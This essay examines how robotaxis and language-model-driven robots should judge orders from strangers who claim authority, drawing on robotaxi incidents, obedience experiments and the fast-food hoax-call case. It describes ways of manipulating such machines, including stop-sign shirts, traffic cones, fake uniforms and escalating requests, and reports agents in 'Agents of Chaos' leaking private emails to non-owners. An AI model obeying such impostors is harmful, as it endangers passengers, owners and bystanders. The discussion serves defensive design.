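# How robots and driverless vehicles should weigh apparent authority in strangers

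## What the problem is and why both errors matter

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a physical body, such as a robot or a driverless vehicle. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists machines that already deliver packages, patrol public spaces as security guards and look after people in elder-care homes. Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, carry paying passengers in several American cities. These machines all work among strangers, meaning people they have no prior reason to know and who are not their owners, operators or registered users.

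Strangers sometimes give orders to robots and driverless vehicles. A police officer holds up a palm at a junction, or a man in a fluorescent vest tells a delivery robot to wait by the loading dock. The machine has to respond before anyone can establish whether the person has the right to give the order. People can stop, rob or misdirect a machine that obeys too readily, but one that is too reluctant to obey may block ambulances or drive through police lines.

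### The terms

A principal is a person or organisation whose instructions the makers designed the machine to follow. In its constitution for the language model Claude, the AI company Anthropic names three kinds: itself, the operators who build products on the model, and the end users. A robotaxi's principals are, roughly, the company that runs it and the passenger who booked it, so the officer at the junction is not a principal.

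The officer does have authority cues. A cue is anything that suggests a right to give orders, such as a uniform, a title, a badge, a flashing light, a traffic cone or a confident manner. A machine can see or hear a cue but can't verify it. A credential is proof of identity or role that is hard to forge and that somebody can check, such as a digitally signed message from a police control room. Police mostly direct traffic with hand signals, which are cues. In *Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), the US National Institute of Justice reported that an expert panel it had sponsored wanted research on a standard electronic way for police to communicate securely with driverless vehicles. Such a system would be much closer to a credential, but the panel noted that it could bring a cybersecurity risk of its own.

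Scope is the set of orders that a given role entitles a person to give. A road worker may hold a robotaxi at a lane closure, but the job doesn't entitle the worker to open its doors or send it to another address. Principals have a scope too. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) collects cases in which a robot should decline an order from its own user, such as when a passenger tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to save time, or a blind owner tells a robot guide dog to go when going is unsafe. The machine therefore has to work out both whether a person is genuine and whether a genuine person of that kind may give this particular order.

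### The two errors

Wrongful deference is obeying someone who has no right to give the order. Wrongful refusal is failing to obey someone who has that right.

| | The machine obeys | The machine refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant is genuine | Correct. An officer waves a robotaxi away from a blocked lane, and it turns round and leaves. | Wrongful refusal. Patrol cars hold back traffic on a freeway, and a robotaxi tries to get past them. |
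| The claimant is false | Wrongful deference. A man wearing a picture of a stop sign brings a robotaxi to a halt. | Correct. A passer-by in a borrowed guard's jacket tells a delivery robot to open its lid, and the lid stays shut. |

The delivery robot is imaginary, but the other three cases happened, all to robotaxis from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. According to a Waymo spokesperson's account carried by InsideEVs, the car in the first case pulled aside, made a multi-point turn and was out of the blocked lane within 90 seconds after its interaction with the officer. The freeway case happened on 6 November 2026, when the California Highway Patrol was holding traffic behind its cars while a crew cleared debris. Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the robotaxi edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, hesitated,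 and fell back into line only after officers closed the gap. The T-shirt was the idea of Jason Carr, an Arizona man who, according to the motoring site CarExpert, wore it at the edge of a road and stopped more than one robotaxi.

These are mild examples, since nobody was hurt by the T-shirt and the patrol cars boxed the robotaxi in. The same failures would be more dangerous if a car obeyed a false order to stop on an empty street at night with a passenger inside, or ignored a real order to stop for a firefighter lying in the road. Regulators have begun to deal with the second kind of failure, and Waymo recalled its whole fleet in November 2026 partly because its cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

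A machine that is stricter about claims of authority will turn away more real officers along with more impostors, unless it also gets better at telling them apart. The designer can help it do so with better evidence, such as a credential or a call to a known police number. The designer can also make mistakes less harmful by choosing an action that does little damage whether or not the claim is true.

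Whether a driverless car can safely refuse an order depends on the order. If it ignores an officer's signal to stop, it keeps driving, and if it ignores a signal to move, it stays in the way of whatever is coming. Refusal is often safer in software, where a chatbot that wrongly declines a request usually does little more than waste somebody's time.

### Why a body changes the matter

Most software can require people to log in, and its operator can decide in advance what each account may do, but a robot or driverless vehicle on the street has to deal with people who haven't logged in. The US Justice Department's community policing office, the COPS Office (2025), sorts first responders' dealings with driverless vehicles into three groups: direct ones, such as reaching into a car to get to a victim; indirect ones, such as hand signals, sirens and flashing lights; and exchanges of documents.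 Any officer, paramedic or firefighter in the city might be involved in any of these, and no operator has a list of their faces. Officers in the focus groups behind that work doubted whether the vehicles would identify an officer in the roadway, let alone respond correctly.

Time is also short in an emergency. At the scene of a shooting in Austin, Texas, an officer had to move a Waymo robotaxi manually. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that it took about 30 seconds for the officer to get into the front seat, then nearly a minute, in contact with Waymo, to disengage the automated driving system and drive the car into a nearby parking garage. Waymo says the whole episode took under three minutes, which is a long time at a shooting.

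A machine with a body also cannot leave the scene the way a chatbot can end a conversation, without leaving anything physically blocked. Futurism described a San Francisco woman whose robotaxi stopped because a man stood in front of it and repeatedly demanded her phone number. He had no uniform and claimed no authority, but he needed neither, because anyone can stop a car that will not run people over by standing in the road. That is the right design, but it gives strangers some control over the machine even when they show no sign of authority.

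Perlo and colleagues point out that embodied systems can hit, cut and bump people, intentionally or not. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, describes how a local fault, a cyberattack or an unsafe decision in one layer of a system can spread to others and end in physical harm. A false order that would make a chatbot write a bad paragraph can therefore make a robot move in a way that injures someone. Staying still can also do harm, for example when a vehicle blocks a fire station's driveway.

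### Two simple rules that fail

One solution is to have the machine obey only its owner. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) comes close to this, arguing that robots should refer any change in their assigned role or commitments back to their users, because a string of requests from elsewhere could otherwise redirect them towards purposes that no one had approved. It extends this concern to directions from people the robots were never assigned to follow. This seems sensible for a household robot, since most errands can wait for a reply, but it soon fails on the road. The National Institute of Justice gives the case of a driverless bus approaching an officer who is diverting traffic round downed power lines. The owner is miles away and does not know that the lines are down.

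The rule also excludes people who have no authority but happen to be right. On Sunday 20 September 2026, a Waymo robotaxi drove into a farmers market in Denver. TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) reports that nobody there knew how to stop it. A stallholder has no general right to direct traffic, but "there are people in front of you" is more information than order, and a machine can act on it without accepting that the stallholder is in charge.

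The opposite rule, to obey anyone in uniform, is easy to exploit because anyone can buy a fluorescent vest. Objects can carry the same kind of authority. Tangermann reported in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (2026) that a man in Denver has been trapping robotaxis with ordinary traffic cones. Even when the uniform is real, the rule ignores the limits of the wearer's authority, so a genuine car-park attendant could send a robotaxi across the city. The rule also leaves out people who have a right to give orders but aren't in uniform, such as plain-clothes detectives.

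Both rules fail because they consider only one fact about the speaker and ignore what is being ordered, where, and the consequences of a mistake. A workable policy must consider all of these, so it matters where in the machine an order arrives and what handles it.

### How a robotaxi decides

Onboard software drives the car. It repeatedly uses data from cameras and other sensors to identify what is around the car and pick a path, with no human approving each step. When it meets something it cannot resolve, it can ask remote assistance, human staff who work elsewhere, for a decision. Waymo (2024) compared this to phoning a friend. The car stays in control while it waits and keeps using its sensor data, and the situation may clear before the answer comes.

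Waymo's *Advice, not control* explains that the answer, when it comes, is advice the driving system can use or reject, and that staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. A US-based group among them, the Event Response Team, handles the harder work of coordinating with emergency responders. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those abroad, so most of the waiting in a case like Austin must come from people working out what is going on.

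Other companies do something similar. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reported on seven of them in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) and found that remote staff give guidance, approvals or clarifications and generally do not steer or brake. Tesla told the senator that its staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. If the connection fails or lags too far, vehicles from several of the companies typically pull over. None of the seven would disclose how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot tell what share of encounters with police reaches a remote worker.

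This arrangement is weaker protection against impostors than it may sound. A car calls for help when its software registers a difficulty, so nothing prompts a call if the software mistakes a picture of a stop sign for a real one with high confidence. A remote assistant who looks at a uniform through the car's camera is still seeing a cue that an impostor could copy. The assistant's advice can also be wrong. The companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance, yet federal investigators found that a Waymo car had passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

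### How a robot run by a language model takes instructions

Many humanoid robots divide the work between two AI models, as SiliconANGLE explains. An embodied reasoning model plans the task, and a vision-language-action model turns the plan into motor commands. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, which Parada introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), works this way. Its reasoning model processes the user's instructions, talks with people, monitors the room and tracks progress until the task is done. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists about a dozen other families of reasoning models for robots, so the design is not unique to Google.

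Instructions reach such a robot as ordinary language. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe how developers stream video, audio or text directly into the reasoning model, and they show Spot, a Boston Dynamics robot, fetching a bag of popcorn on a plain-language command. This is convenient, but the owner's voice, a passer-by's voice and the words on a placard all come in through the same microphones and cameras. Unless the developer adds a way to tell these sources apart and rank them, the model can judge an instruction only by its content and context. Perlo and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a scene or text that such a model turns into a dangerous movement.

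Experiments on software agents suggest how robots might respond to strangers by default. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers asked language-model agents they did not own to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most of these requests, disclosing 124 email records, and balked only at those that looked openly suspicious. These agents had no bodies, so the result applies to robots only by analogy. But the reasoning models in robots are closely related to those in the experiment, and robots in lobbies or on pavements will regularly hear polite, harmless-sounding requests from strangers.

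Robot developers have built in some caution. According to Parada, the new Gemini model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, and Google has a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the model asks for human intervention when it is uncertain. Neither stopping nor asking for help establishes who is speaking. The safe stop works for everybody, like the robotaxi's brakes, and a request for help only passes the question to a person who may have no better evidence.

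### The order of the task

People have long had to tell real officers from false ones and have often done it badly, so the experiments and crimes that document their mistakes are a good place to start. The first step in design is to decide who may give the machine which orders, because it cannot check a claim against a rule that nobody has written. Next, the machine must recognise the person and the command. It can then judge how likely the claim is to be genuine, confirm it by a route that the claimant does not control, and act acceptably while it waits. Testing comes last and must cover wrongful refusal and wrongful deference together, because a machine could pass a test for only one of them by always obeying or never obeying.

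## When people obey uniforms and titles: the experiments

Since the 1970s, psychologists have sent assistants in uniform into the street to give orders to passers-by. The assistants had no right to give these orders, so each pedestrian who obeyed made a small mistake in deferring to them. Other researchers tested obedience to orders that seemed to endanger someone's health or life, in a laboratory at Yale University and on hospital wards.

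A robot need not make the mistakes these people made, but the remote assistants who advise it and the engineers who choose which cues it looks for are people, and could make the same mistakes. An impostor will also probably begin by trying on a robot whatever works on humans.

### A guard on a Brooklyn street

In Bickman's *The Social Power of a Uniform* (1974), an experimenter dressed as a civilian, a milkman or a guard stopped pedestrians and told them to pick up a paper bag, give a dime to a stranger, or move away from a bus stop. Bonsor gives the details in *Situational Factors Research (OCR GCSE Psychology)*, a set of notes for British school exams. Four men of similar build played the experimenter, and they stopped 153 adults aged 18 to 61, each of whom met only one costume and one order. The civilian wore a sports jacket and tie, the milkman carried bottles, and the guard had a police-style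 uniform with a badge but no gun. If someone balked at picking up the bag, the experimenter said he had a bad back, according to Vaia's *Bickman Obedience Study*.

People obeyed the guard more often than the civilian or the milkman. When the order was to give someone a dime, 33% of people obeyed the civilian and 89% obeyed the guard, according to Coglode's *We have a strong tendency to comply with those in charge*. If Bickman divided the 153 pedestrians evenly among the nine combinations of costume and order, each group had 17 people. A 20-point gap between groups that small could easily be due to chance, but a 56-point gap is very unlikely to be.

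The milkman also wore a uniform, and it told people exactly what his job was, but Bonsor reports no significant difference between him and the civilian. So people seem to have responded to a hint of police power rather than to uniforms in general. Yet most people obeyed the guard when he told them to pay for someone else's parking, even though that order was outside any guard's job and he had no more right than a milkman to give it.

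Bickman then tested whether people obeyed because the guard was watching them. In another part of Brooklyn, the experimenter gave the dime order to 48 more adults, dressed as a guard or a civilian, and either stayed nearby or walked away before they could act. People again obeyed the guard more often than the civilian, and it made no difference whether he stayed. Bickman concluded that the guard's power probably came from legitimacy, meaning that people thought he had a right to give the order. Fear of punishment, he reasoned, should have faded once the guard left. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. With only about a dozen people in each of the four groups, the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect of being watched.

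### Uniforms against suits

In a 1984 study, the psychologist Brad Bushman repeated the dime order with a wider choice of clothes. Wilson's *Why firefighters get the girl more often than the average bloke* (2017) recounts how Bushman stood by an expired parking meter looking miserable while an assistant stopped 150 pedestrians and told them to give Bushman a dime. The assistant wore a firefighter's uniform with a badge, a business suit, or greasy overalls and shoes with holes in them. Behaviour Change's *Give him a dime!* (2014), a student account from the University of Warwick, adds that the assistant told anyone who hesitated that he had no change himself. In a second study, from 1988, a woman gave the order in a dark-blue uniform of no particular service, in business dress, or dressed as a panhandler.

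Bushman also asked the people who paid why they had done so. He classed some of their answers as "unquestioned obedience", which seems to cover answers such as "because he told me to".

| What the assistant wore | 1984, man: complied | 1984: reasons classed as unquestioned obedience | 1988, woman: complied | 1988: reasons classed as unquestioned obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 82% | 64% | 72% | 72% |
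| Business dress | 50% | 48% | 48% | 62.5% |
| Shabby clothes | 45% | 23% | 52% | 27% |

Nearly half of the pedestrians paid when a scruffy man told them to, but that was mostly kindness and shouldn't be counted as deference. The uniform's own effect is the increase in compliance over shabby clothes, which was 37 points in 1984 and 20 points in 1988. In 1984, compliance was 32 points higher for the uniform than for the suit. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 17 points either way, so the difference is real but its size is uncertain. The suit had almost no effect. Compliance was 5 points higher for the suit than for the overalls in 1984 and 4 points lower than for the panhandler's clothes in 1988, and both differences are well within chance.

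Behaviour Change's *Uniforms* (2014) reports that the woman in business dress got no more dimes than the panhandler, but the people who gave her money were far more likely to cite obedience as their reason. Business dress may therefore change how people explain their actions without changing the actions themselves. However, they gave these explanations afterwards, and people do not always know why they acted as they did.

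According to Behaviour Change, older pedestrians in Bushman's 1984 study complied more often than younger ones when the assistant was in uniform. The instruction was again outside the scope of the uniformed person's role, since a fire service does not run parking meters.

A uniform can also affect people's behaviour when its wearer asks for nothing. The trade site Police1 describes an experiment in which drivers broke far fewer turning rules at a junction when a person in a police-style uniform stood on the pavement near the corner. The uniform had no badge and matched no police department in the area. Bushman's woman in dark blue got the same kind of response with a costume that matched no service at all. People appear to respond to the general look of a uniform without checking whether it belongs to a local service. A machine could easily make that check by storing a picture of every local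 uniform, but an impostor could then get round it by buying the right one.

### Moving the authority out of the room

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale, which ran from August 1961 to May 1962, tested how far people would obey orders that seemed to cause serious harm. Milgram (1963) started from the observation that people ordinarily obey commands from a legitimate authority.

In Milgram's experiments, a volunteer, called the teacher, read word pairs to a learner in the next room. After each mistake, the teacher pressed a switch that was supposed to give the learner an electric shock. The switches were labeled in steps from 15 to 450 volts. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, and in most versions he cried out and demanded to stop. An experimenter told the teacher to continue. Milgram counted teachers as obedient if they went up to 450 volts.

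Most accounts give only the headline figure of about 65%, but Milgram ran 23 versions with very different results. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, used his original data sheets to pool 21 of them, with 740 participants, of whom 323, or 43.6%, went to the end. These are the versions that bear most on who gave the order and how:

| What Milgram arranged | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
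| Baseline: experimenter in the room, learner's cries audible through the wall | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Experimenter called away, leaving a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Experimenter called away, leaving recorded instructions | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Learner mentions heart trouble at the start, at Yale | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| The same, with different actors | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| The same, in a dingy office in the industrial town of Bridgeport | 19 of 40 (47.5%) |
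| Another apparent volunteer put in charge of the shock level | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Another apparent volunteer only suggests the shock level | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Participant chooses the shock level alone | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about continuing | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |

People were much less likely to obey when the experimenter was absent. Haslam and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each feature affects the odds of obeying (the number of people who obeyed divided by the number who did not) while holding the others fixed. The coefficient for the experimenter's absence was −1.14, so absence multiplied the odds by e^−1.14, or about 0.32. In the baseline version the odds were 25 to 15, or 1.67. Multiplying that by 0.32 gives about 0.53, which corresponds to an obedience rate of 35%.

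Milgram's participants obeyed less when the experimenter left the room, which seems to conflict with Bickman's finding that pedestrians still obeyed a guard who had walked away. But pedestrians could obey the guard in a few seconds, while Milgram's participants had to decide up to thirty times to hurt someone, with nobody there to press them. A false officer can probably tell a delivery robot to wait and leave at once, but may have to stay to get a person to do something long and unpleasant.

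The pooled analysis found no reliable effect of setting on obedience, though textbooks often use the Bridgeport version to show that a prestigious setting makes people obey. CUNY's *Obedience To Authority*, for instance, lists it among the changes that reduced the experimenter's authority. Obedience fell from 65% to 47.5% in Bridgeport, but it fell nearly as far, to 50%, when Milgram stayed at Yale and changed only the actors. With 40 people, each rate has a margin of error of about 15 points. Prestige may still matter in other ways. *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings* (Dolan, 2024) describes later studies in which the perceived status of a scientific field affected how willing people were to follow orders.

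The evidence that an authority's status affects obedience is also weaker than people often assume. When the experimenter had put a volunteer in charge, 55% of participants went to the highest shock level. Textbooks treat a 20% result as proof that people do not obey their equals, but in that version the volunteer (really an actor) only suggested shock levels. Haslam and colleagues think the 20% figure was low because there was no clear order. Their model even linked a less legitimate authority with more obedience, but they say this result may be unreliable because several features changed together in those versions.

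Of the factors measured, a direct order had the largest effect. Without one, the odds of going to the end were about one-sixteenth as high. Disagreement also had a strong effect, whether from a second experimenter or from fellow teachers who refused to continue. Peer pressure to obey had much less effect. When two fellow teachers urged them on, 29 of 40 people (72.5%) went to the end, which is not far above the baseline.

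Participants obeyed more when they were farther from the victim, but less when they were farther from the experimenter. When they had to hold the learner's hand on the shock plate, 12 of 40 obeyed to the end. When somebody else pressed the switch and they only read out the words, 37 of 40 did. A remote assistant for a robotaxi is far from both the person giving the order and the people the order might hurt. Distance from the person giving the order should make the assistant harder to pressure, while distance from the potential victims should make a harmful order easier to approve. Milgram never tested the two together, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

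### How far to trust Milgram

Milgram set out to get a high rate of obedience. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) draws on historians' archival work to argue that he adjusted the procedure until most people obeyed, then edited his teaching film to show the most striking cases and play down resistance. The headline rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often people obey in general. Comparisons between versions of the experiment are less affected, because the versions share most of the procedure. They are still somewhat unreliable, since tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going.

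Some participants also doubted that the shocks were real. Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata, compared participants' stated beliefs with the shocks they gave, but Milgram did not publish the analysis. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, recovered it and found that in 18 of the 23 versions, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not. In PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims*, Perry says that obedience depended on "commonsense judgements" by people who were convinced to different degrees.

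This is a serious objection to the idea that most people will kill on command, but it is less clear how much of the obedience it explains. Someone who has just given a stranger 450 volts has a strong motive to say it never seemed real, so obedience may have produced some of the reported doubt. People also obey at high rates even when researchers find no doubters. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, ran a shortened version of the experiment in Poland, with an actor as the professor, and questioned the participants carefully at the end. All of them had believed the shocks were real, and 36 of the 40 in the standard condition had pressed all ten switches they were asked to press.

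Psychologists also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought that they entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as instruments of the experimenter and stopped feeling responsible. Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who led *Meta-Milgram*) and Stephen Reicher think instead that people follow an authority when they identify with its cause, in this case science. *Shock Treatment* (2015), a restaging of the experiments, supports this view partly by arguing that Nazi officials such as Adolf Eichmann were committed and inventive rather than blindly obedient. Supporters also point to the four set phrases the experimenter used when participants hesitated. The first, "Please continue", and the next two generally worked. The fourth, that they had no choice, always led to refusal.

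Grzyb and Dolinski are not persuaded. They note that a polite request from a superior can work as an order, and that the fourth phrase contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave. They also cite research in which people obeyed just as often when the study was a commercial marketing test, which gave them no scientific cause to believe in. They give more credit to a third explanation, that people dread confrontation. In versions of the experiment where participants could stop without openly defying the experimenter, an average of 11% went to the end, compared with 55% where stopping meant a confrontation.

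Recordings of the sessions also cast doubt on the idea that people were serving science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of 136 tapes. Participants were supposed to follow a five-step routine of question, check, announcement, shock and correct answer. None of the fully obedient participants kept to it throughout. They broke it in 48.4% of their shock sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams, compared with 30.6% for people who eventually refused. Timing may explain some of that gap, since the obedient participants sat through more of the stretch in which the screaming was worst and everyone made more errors. Still, this is odd behaviour for someone devoted to a memory experiment. The experimenter rarely corrected them, so in practice he enforced little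 besides the shocks.

It matters a good deal for a machine which explanation is right. If people obeyed mostly because they dreaded a scene, a robot could be free of that pressure, since software does not feel such dread, but a human remote assistant with an angry officer on the line could not. Identification with a cause has a closer parallel in software, because a language model trained to be helpful might go along with a stranger whose aim sounds worthwhile. That is a guess, although the software agents in *Agents of Chaos* did resist mainly when a request looked openly suspicious.

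Replications suggest that Milgram's basic result still holds, at least up to the shock level that researchers can now ethically use. Jerry Burger at Santa Clara University stopped at 150 volts and found rates only slightly lower than Milgram's, according to Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times*. The Polish rate of 90% came from a procedure that stopped at the same voltage and also left out the learner's last plea for release, so it doesn't show that Poles in 2025 are more obedient than Americans in 1961. CUNY reports that rates from full and partial versions around the world have ranged from 16% among Australian women to 90% in Spain and the Netherlands. Because the rates vary so much, any single one is a weak basis for design.

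### Nurses and an unknown doctor

In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues published *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships*, in which a man calling himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on duty and told each to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten. None of the nurses knew the man or the drug. The researchers had planted a box of sugar capsules labelled as Astroten, with a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams. Hospital rules also forbade nurses to take such an order by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the dose before an observer stopped them.

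The caller offered even less evidence of his authority than Bickman's guard. He had only a title, a manner and a plausible reason to call, all of which can be conveyed by phone. Criminals who pose as police officers on the phone use the same method. The nurses had good evidence against the order, because the maximum dose was printed on the box in their hands.

Eleven years later, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson published *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders*, which reached nearly the opposite result. A caller again ordered an overdose by telephone, but this time the drug was Valium, which nurses knew well, and the dose was about three times the usual maximum. The caller used the name of a doctor on the hospital's staff, and the nurses were free to talk to colleagues before acting. Only 2 of the 18 nurses were ready to give the dose as ordered.

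Chance cannot account for a fall from 95% to 11%, even with samples this small, but it is hard to say which change caused it because Rank and Jacobson made them all at once. Nurses who know a drug can tell from experience that a dose is wrong, and don't have to weigh a doctor's word against a label they have never seen. Talking to a colleague gives them a second opinion, and company if they refuse. The doctor's familiar name should have made nurses more likely to obey, since a known doctor has a better claim to obedience than an unknown one, which suggests that the other changes had a strong effect. Nursing had also had eleven years to change, and nurses in 1977 may have been more willing to question a doctor.

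Milgram's experiments offer some independent support for the role of colleagues, since only 10% of his participants continued to the end after two actors playing fellow teachers had refused. The comparison is imperfect because those actors defied the experimenter in front of the participant, while the nurses only had somebody to ask. No similar evidence isolates the effect of knowing the drug, although it plausibly mattered.

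Hofling's study shows that trained professionals will act on a title alone in a setting where they are used to taking orders from people who hold it. Rank and Jacobson's later study shows that changes in working conditions can make most people stop and question the order, even when it appears to come from a doctor they know.

### People do not see it coming

People generally do not predict these results. Bickman gave college students descriptions of encounters like those in his street experiment, and they did not rate the guard as more powerful or legitimate than the milkman or the civilian. Bonsor adds that 189 Smith College students, asked to predict what they and others would do, expected fewer people to obey the guard than actually had.

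The gap between predicted and actual obedience was much larger in Milgram's experiments. Yale psychology students predicted that 1.2% of participants would go to 450 volts, according to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*, while 65% of those in his first published experiment did. The actual rate was about 500 times what psychiatrists predicted after reading a description of the baseline version, so they expected roughly one person in 800 to obey. Hofling also described his telephone call to a separate group of 12 nurses and 21 nursing students. Ten of the nurses and all of the students said they would not give the drug.

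One likely reason is that a written description leaves out the pressure people feel when refusing a man in uniform in the street, where it means an awkward scene with someone who may have the authority to make trouble for them. If fear of confrontation is as strong as some of the research on Milgram suggests, people who answer a questionnaire would miss the main thing that drives their behaviour.

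People also think they are harder to fool than others. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, describe research on advertisements that used fake experts. The training that worked best first showed people that they had fallen for such an advertisement, then gave them simple rules for spotting fake experts. Training for remote assistants could follow the same order, starting with a staged call from a fake officer and then teaching them how to recognise one.

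A company should therefore be wary of setting a robot's policy by asking staff or customers what they would do if a guard stopped them, because their answers would overstate how good a safeguard human judgement is. For the same reason, a company that relies on remote assistants to catch impostors should use staged encounters to measure how often they do.

### What a designer can use

The best-supported finding about cues is that a police-like or official uniform makes people more likely to carry out a small, quick order. Bickman found this with men giving the orders in Brooklyn, and Bushman found it again with a man and then with a woman. All of this work is American and more than thirty-five years old, and the size of the effect varied a lot. A business suit had no clear effect on what people did. None of these studies measured how many people in uniform are genuine, so they don't show that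 a machine should ignore uniforms. They do show that people are more likely to obey a uniformed person even when the order is unrelated to that person's job. A machine can avoid this by checking that an order falls within the role before giving the uniform any weight. A firefighter's jacket would then count toward a request to move a robotaxi away from a hydrant, but not toward a request to open its doors for a parcel.

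The strongest result in Milgram's data is that clear, direct orders produced far more obedience than suggestions or a free choice. An impostor can easily adopt a commanding tone, so a machine should not treat it as evidence that the speaker is genuine. It should use the wording only to work out what the speaker wants. Milgram's shocks also rose in small steps, and Grzyb and Dolinski mention one theory that people went on because each shock was only slightly worse than the one before. A stranger could try this on a delivery robot by asking it to wait, then to come closer, then to turn round, and finally to open its lid. The robot should judge the order to open its lid as if it had come first, because comparing each order only with the last would leave it open to this trick.

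There is little evidence that a grand setting makes people obey, so a designer need not worry much about whether a false guard stands in a bank or a car park. Other people have more influence. Participants who saw someone else refuse, or heard two authorities disagree, mostly stopped obeying, and nurses who knew the drug and could consult colleagues mostly questioned a dangerous order. This suggests that a remote assistant should have a colleague to consult and a clear right to refuse a caller who claims to be a police officer. A machine's closest equivalent to knowing the drug is knowing what is normal and safe, such as the usual route past a road closure or the rule that a delivery robot's lid opens only for the customer, and it should keep using that knowledge after someone in uniform tells it to do something.

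In all of these experiments, the right response was to refuse, or at least to ask questions. The results can help designers reduce wrongful deference, but they don't measure how many genuine orders a more suspicious machine would refuse.

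## When people believe confidence and a good story

Between 1994 and 2004, a man pretending to be a police officer telephoned McDonald's and other fast-food restaurants in the United States and persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. They couldn't see a uniform over the telephone, so he relied on his voice and his story, as the caller in Hofling's study of nurses had done.

### The strip-search calls

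The best-documented call reached a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky, on 9 April 2004. The Kentucky Court of Appeals set out the facts in *McDonald's Corporation v. Louise Ogborn, Donna J. Summers, and Kim Dockery* (2009). The caller told Donna Summers, an assistant manager, that he was investigating the theft of a purse or wallet by an employee of the restaurant. He described a female suspect, and Summers thought the description fitted Louise Ogborn, who was eighteen and had just finished her shift. Because Summers herself matched the description to Ogborn, even a vague one would have made the caller seem well informed.

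The caller then had Summers offer Ogborn a choice between being searched in the office and being arrested and searched at the police station. A search by her own managers probably seemed milder than an arrest, and Ogborn agreed to it. The caller had her undress gradually. Summers took her clothes and phone out of the room, which made it hard for her to leave or call anyone. Ogborn kept objecting and asking to go.

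When the caller wanted a man to watch Ogborn, Summers fetched a cook, Jason Bradley. Bradley talked to the caller for several minutes, told Summers in strong language that the situation was unacceptable, and went back to work. The caller then asked Summers whether she was married, and at his suggestion she summoned her fiancé, Walter Nix, who did not work there. Over nearly two hours, Nix followed the caller's instructions and sexually assaulted Ogborn. After Nix left, Summers handed the phone to a maintenance worker, Tom Simms. He and several other employees decided that the call was a fraud. It ended more than three hours after it began.

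Bradley objected to what was happening in the office, which would have been wrong even if the caller had been a policeman. Simms and his colleagues realised the caller was a fraud. Either was reason enough to refuse, but Bradley's refusal did not protect Ogborn, because he took no further action. A robot that refuses a fake officer but doesn't report him makes much the same mistake, since he can try the next robot.

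A newcomer will not necessarily see through a trick that has worn down the people already involved. Nix was a newcomer too, and he did more harm than anyone. He came because his fiancée had asked him to, which may have made the caller seem genuine. The court observed that Ogborn faced the real authority of her supervisors as well as the caller's false police authority. The caller only had to convince Summers, whose position then did much to make Ogborn comply. Similarly, someone posing as a police officer does not need to fool a robotaxi if he can convince the remote assistant who advises it.

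The caller succeeded more than thirty times at McDonald's restaurants alone, and people reported more than 70 such calls in 30 states. Managers who hung up on him had little reason to report it, so nobody can tell from these numbers how gullible managers are in general. Even if only one manager in fifty had believed him, a hundred calls would have given him an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^100). A thief can try one delivery robot after another just as easily, and because a fleet shares its software, a trick that works on one robot will probably work on the rest.

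McDonald's lawyers knew about the earlier calls. The court found the evidence sufficient to conclude that the company had consciously decided not to warn or train its staff, and that a proper warning would have prevented the calls from succeeding again. But in its statement, published in ABC News' *McDonald's Response*, the company cited guidance sent out before 2004 and a manual in every American restaurant, which included a rule against searching anyone and a warning that no real police force would ask staff to do so. Having the rule in a manual doesn't mean the manager on duty had read it, and after hearing four weeks of evidence, the jury sided with Ogborn.

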